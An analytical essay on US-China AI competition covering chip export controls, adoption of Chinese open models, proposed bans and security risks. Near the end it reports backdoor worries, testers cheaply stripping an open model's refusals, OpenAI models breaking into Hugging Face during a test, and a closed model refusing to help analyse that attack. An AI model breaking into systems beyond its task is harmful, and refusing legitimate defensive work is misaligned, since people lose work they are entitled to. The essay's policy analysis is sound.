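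They also had more American chips than export controls were meant to allow. Some rented them abroad, and the White House says that Moonshot used banned ones. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provided Chinese companies with computing power from Southeast Asian data centers and that US authorities suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Amodei wrote in 2025 that smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but would find it hard to hide $100 billion. That may be true of smuggling, but renting was legal, so companies that rented chips had no need to hide them.

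Taken together, this suggests that the controls slowed China somewhat, and much less than their supporters hoped.

### What the controls cost America

Lost sales are the easiest cost to measure. When the US blocked the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to *Trump's restrictions on Nvidia's China sales may not be enough* (Kahn, 2025). GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy* reports that the actual charge was $4.5 billion. Nvidia had earned $17 billion from Chinese customers in the previous fiscal year, when earlier controls were already in place.

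Allen argues that lost sales to China cost less than they seem to, because Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for everyone who wanted them. Any chip it didn't sell to a Chinese company could go to another buyer, most likely an American one. This argument applies to chips that Nvidia hasn't made yet, as long as the shortage lasts, but not to finished H20s, which Nvidia had designed for China.

Helen Toner, a director at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, said the controls had done less visible harm by alerting China to the strategic importance of chips and giving companies around the world a reason to avoid American components. She told Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI ex–board member Helen Toner says revoking ban on Nvidia AI chip*, that she had "mixed feelings" and that it was an open question whether the controls had been wise.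 But she thought the US should keep them, since it had already "paid the price".

That sounds like the sunk-cost fallacy, but it contains a better argument. If China will keep building its own chips either way, lifting the controls would give up whatever they still achieve without recovering what they have cost. However, the US is still losing sales, so some of the cost is yet to come. Toner was more positive by May 2025, when she told Congress that the controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of it, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025).

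No comparable figure exists for the gain. Several billion dollars a year is a low price if a few months' lead in AI could decide which country is the stronger military power, as Amodei believes, but a high one if the lead mostly affects which company sells more subscriptions. Critics who say that the controls have cost more than they gained need to argue that the lead matters mostly for sales, and evidence about Nvidia's revenue doesn't show that.

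They have a better case against how the US has run the controls. CSIS says the worst choice is strict rules with large loopholes and weak enforcement, which bring nearly all the drawbacks of controls without the benefits. In early 2025 the agency responsible had fewer than 600 employees to police all American exports with military uses, of which chips are a small part. Its plan to restrict sales of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, leaked months before taking effect in December 2024, and Huawei stockpiled at least a year's supply.

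## Whether closed and restricted American models hand developers to China

Reddy's warning about developers could hold even if Chinese models stayed a few months behind. Developers who want an open model would only have to find that the best ones are Chinese, and then keep using them.

Reddy expects network effects to keep developers on Chinese models. A startup that fine-tunes Qwen may publish its version on Hugging Face, where the next startup finds it and has a reason to choose Qwen too. Alibaba can also learn from outsiders' improvements. Qwen doesn't have to be the best model for this to work. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) says that DeepSeek's early models appealed to users because they were free, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs.

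But this effect didn't protect Meta. Its open model family, Llama, had a head start, and many Chinese labs built their first models on it. By Reddy's logic, developers should have stayed with Llama, but in September 2025 Qwen overtook it as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. The Chinese labs that started with Llama didn't stay tied to the United States either, since they went on to build their own models. Reddy could reply that Meta lost developers because its models fell behind, and that Chinese labs will keep their developers as long as they keep releasing good models. That is probably right, but it also means an American lab could win developers back with a better free model.

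Replacing a Chinese model can take months, but that hardly ties a company to China for good. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security and China Select Committees (2026) published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. The food delivery company DoorDash told them that replacing a Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could move most other uses almost immediately, according to the news blog Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

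### How many developers use Chinese models

Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The House committees put the Chinese share at 41% for the year before their report. If both sources counted downloads the same way, the Chinese share more than doubled in a little over a year. In September 2025, 63% of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on the site were built on Chinese models.

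Download counts are hard to interpret, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers with it, while an automated test might download the same file every night. Derivatives are better evidence of a network effect, because somebody had to do some work to make each one, but many may have no users. Neither figure covers closed models, which nobody can download, so Chinese models could have most of the downloads and still only a small part of the market.

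OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models through one service, counts the tokens each model processes, which is a closer measure of actual use. In July 2026, the five most popular models of the previous month were all Chinese, according to ABC News' *Cheaper, open and intelligent* (2026). In October, the top three were all Chinese, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

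But OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, or that run open models on their own machines. Its customers are probably also unusually willing to switch models, so they could drop Chinese ones as quickly as they took them up. Token counts are also a poor measure of revenue. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens and Claude Fable 5 cost $50. At those prices, DeepSeek could produce ten times as many tokens as Anthropic and still earn less.

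Airbnb uses customized versions of Qwen, running on American infrastructure, for customer support, where one assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main in-house model in its coding product Cursor, on a model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified the underlying model. Other companies may be using Chinese models without anyone noticing, so surveys and public announcements probably miss some use. These examples don't show how common such use is, and the committees call them "illustrative, not exhaustive".

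The most repeated adoption figure is 80%, but reports disagree about whom it describes. Cotton (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the commerce secretary that nearly 80% of US startups build applications on Chinese models, citing a paper from a congressional commission on China. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, apply the figure only to developers who already build with open-source tools. Their version is closer to the apparent source, a guess that Martin Casado, a partner at their venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, gave The Economist in August 2025. He put the chance that a startup was using a Chinese model at 80%, but only among startups that came to the firm with products built on open models.

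The startup accelerator Y Combinator surveyed founders in its network and found that nearly half used open-weight models in their products, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. If 80% of those founders used Chinese models, that would be about 40% of everyone surveyed, or half the share Cotton gave. Many of them probably also use closed American models.

### What China gets in return

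So far China has earned little from some of this use. The House committees reported that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, and that leading Chinese labs were making heavy losses, which state investment and subsidized computing helped them bear. Meinhardt and colleagues were unsure whether the ways Chinese labs make money from open models would last.

The committees argue that the drawbacks of relying on Chinese models will come later. Kimi K3's license already requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. This is a better argument that developers could become dependent on China than Reddy's comparison with app stores. If the license terms changed, Airbnb could keep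 its current Qwen model but might lose access to the next version. That would hurt because models become outdated within months, and Airbnb would then look for another supplier.

It is less clear whether a developer who wanted to switch would find a good American open model. The committees found that the highest-ranked one stood tenth in the latest independent ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. This supports Reddy's complaint about the lack of American alternatives, and it means developers depend on Chinese models more than the cost of switching suggests.

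Political influence is harder to measure. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, found that Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions, and that newer models do so more. Even a copy running on American machines may deny the Tiananmen Square massacre. Abacus.AI's retrained Qwen suggests that a company can remove much of this bias, but most companies have little reason to do so. The bias matters a good deal in a search engine or a school, but hardly at all in a customer support bot.

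### Limits on releasing American models

Reddy blames American labs for staying closed. Washington has talked about forcing them to, but has not done it.

The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that never became law, could have effectively stopped American developers from releasing open weights. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, backed it after news that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a Llama model. In reply, Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* argued that limits on American open models would hand much of the world market to America's adversaries. Reddy made the same argument in her GeekWire interview more than a year later. A proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to license AI developers and impose export controls, which could have hit open models especially hard, also failed.

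Ramaswamy and Perault think such proposals did harm anyway by making developers afraid to release open models. The proposals may have discouraged some companies, but Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when the threat was most serious.

Policy then turned in favor of open models. The Biden administration exempted them from its last export rule, and in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan included a section on encouraging them. The White House set up a voluntary review of new closed models in August 2026, with a provision that nothing in the text restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

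American labs therefore stay closed mainly because it is profitable. Nvidia could afford to fund open models because it can sell chips to whoever runs them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American startup that released its first open model, Beam, in October 2026.

### The June 2026 controls on Fable and Mythos

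On 12 June 2026 Anthropic revealed that the Commerce Department had ordered it to stop offering its closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to anyone outside the United States. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the country, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Gordon (2026) in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone.

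The suspension kept Anthropic's best models off the market only briefly, and by the start of September the company was offering the public a successor, Fable 5.1. But the suspension was very good publicity for open models. Z.ai, a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 and told customers that frontier AI should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules". Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% in a day. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. He expected companies and governments to look at models from other countries.

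This is better evidence for Reddy's point about dependence than any example she gives. A company that had built its product on Fable 5 lost access to the model overnight, which couldn't have happened with a model running on its own machines. It is harder to show that the order moved many developers to Chinese models. Chinese companies made the four most used models on OpenRouter that week, but Anthropic announced the suspension on a Friday, so most of that use came before it. Low prices had probably done more than the order to attract developers.

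### The debate over banning Chinese models

In 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways to discourage the use of Chinese models. One was to let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Another was to put Chinese labs on the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist. Officials who worried that these plans would hurt innovation stopped them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. A government committee had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off, according to The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

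The Entity List is an odd tool for this purpose, because it restricts what companies may export to a listed firm. Zhipu is already on the list, and Mozilla's chief technology officer still used its GLM-5.2 model to manage his calendar and email. Listing Moonshot might deter large companies from using Kimi, but it wouldn't by itself stop anyone from running a downloaded copy.

Kimi K3 revived the idea of a ban in July 2026. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman interviewed Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire's plan would forbid American businesses to buy access from Chinese AI companies, American cloud providers to host Chinese models, and anyone in the world to run those models on American chips. It would exempt American open models and wouldn't punish individuals for downloading Chinese ones.

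Most of the world's developers are outside the United States, so only the chip rule would have much effect on the developers Reddy worries about. Without it, a developer in India could keep using Qwen while American competitors paid more. But the rule would give that developer a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips.

Technology companies objected quickly. Y Combinator and 178 other signatories wrote on 22 July that restrictions would raise American startups' costs while foreign competitors kept their access. Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others published a second letter, arguing that open models strengthen competition and may improve safety. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that Nvidia sells the chips open models run on, and that startups such as Replit want cheaper models to build on. OpenAI also signed the second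 letter, which is more surprising because a ban would remove some of its competition. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not want the government deciding which models companies can offer.

The Atlantic Council article, written by a partner at a venture capital firm with AI investments, says the government should punish bad conduct, such as using fraudulent accounts for distillation, and not restrict the code. It also raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup had improved, or a version hosted in Europe. McGuire's plan answers part of that question, but officials would still have to decide how much retraining makes a model American.

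The White House never chose a general ban. In late July it defended open models while accusing Moonshot of theft, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). By mid-October it had not added the accused labs to the Entity List, Zhou reports. On 18 November Reuters reported that the administration was considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which would discourage their use but anger industry and Beijing less than a ban would. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the next day.

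Congress has focused on the government's use of Chinese models. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them. The Senate's draft defense bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, including fine-tuned versions, which would presumably cover Abacus.AI's Smaug models. Neither bill had become law by mid-October. The House committees recommended similar bans in November, and their chairmen asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing power.

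That last request is close to what Reddy wants. Cotton, too, wants customers around the world to build on American models. So some of the strongest opponents of Chinese models agree with her about the danger. They disagree with her mostly about whether Americans should keep using Chinese models in the meantime.

### The security case

In his letter, Cotton warns that Chinese models may contain backdoors, hidden behavior that a particular input triggers, and that inspecting the weights offers little assurance. He also says the models write worse code for American users, which matters because defense contractors use Cursor. McGuire adds that the danger comes from the models' Chinese origin, whether or not they are open. A company could try to train the bad behavior out, but couldn't confirm that it had succeeded by inspecting the weights alone.

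The public evidence points to insecure code rather than deliberate backdoors. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China, according to Just Security. This could be deliberate or a side effect of training the model to avoid those topics. Either way, companies should check the code it writes, as they should with any model.

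Running a Chinese model on American machines means no data has to go to China, but the model could still contain a backdoor. That risk is small for a company that uses Qwen to sort support tickets and much larger for one writing software for power stations, so the proposed limits on government and critical infrastructure make more sense than a general ban. Sensitive and ordinary uses can't be fully separated, though, since code written for a startup can end up with a defense contractor.

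A separate problem with open models, including the American ones Reddy wants, is that nobody can recall their weights after release. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its maker can block users or shut it down, as Anthropic did in June. The inability to recall weights also weakens the case for a ban, which couldn't reach the copies of Kimi K3 that people already have.

Amodei, whose company didn't sign the industry letter, took a middle position in a post on 27 July. He opposed banning open models, calling a ban protectionist and ineffective, and preferred to limit China's access to chips, prevent distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models. He also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests that Anthropic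 may be trying to get rid of its main open competitors indirectly. Anthropic would certainly benefit if they disappeared, but that isn't evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more from broad access.

### Whether the predicted disasters have happened

Reddy exaggerated when she dismissed the dangers of open models in early 2026, but she could fairly say that the worst predictions had not come true. The record has since worsened. In late September and early October, attackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports that the House committees cite, they used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The crime was serious but far from catastrophic, and the attackers might have managed it with other tools.

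A September test is more worrying. An American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The open model originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but testers cut the refusal rate to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

Those five months were useful because Anthropic had given Mythos to selected institutions in about 15 countries so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had anything similar. If open models caught up with closed ones completely, as Reddy hopes, defenders would lose this head start and some of their safety.

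But open models can help defenders too, and closed ones can cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hugging Face asked a closed American model to help analyze the attack, but the model refused because the requests looked like hacking. Hugging Face then successfully analyzed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open model it ran on its own machines.

Just Security proposes testing all highly capable models, open and closed, for dangerous skills in hacking and biological weapons and for the risk that they escape human control. Only models that passed could enter the American market. This would treat American and Chinese labs alike. China already screens models before public release, though mainly for political content. The proposal also seems practical, since British and American testers published an assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities within a week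 of its launch.

The test would have to be stricter for an open model. Testers would need to remove its safeguards first, because somebody else will, and test it before release, because the weights can't be recalled afterward. An American agency couldn't stop Moonshot from publishing a model that failed. It could keep the model off American clouds, but criminals could still download it. American labs would probably obey the rule, so if the tests blocked many open models, developers outside the United States would have even more reason to use Chinese ones.
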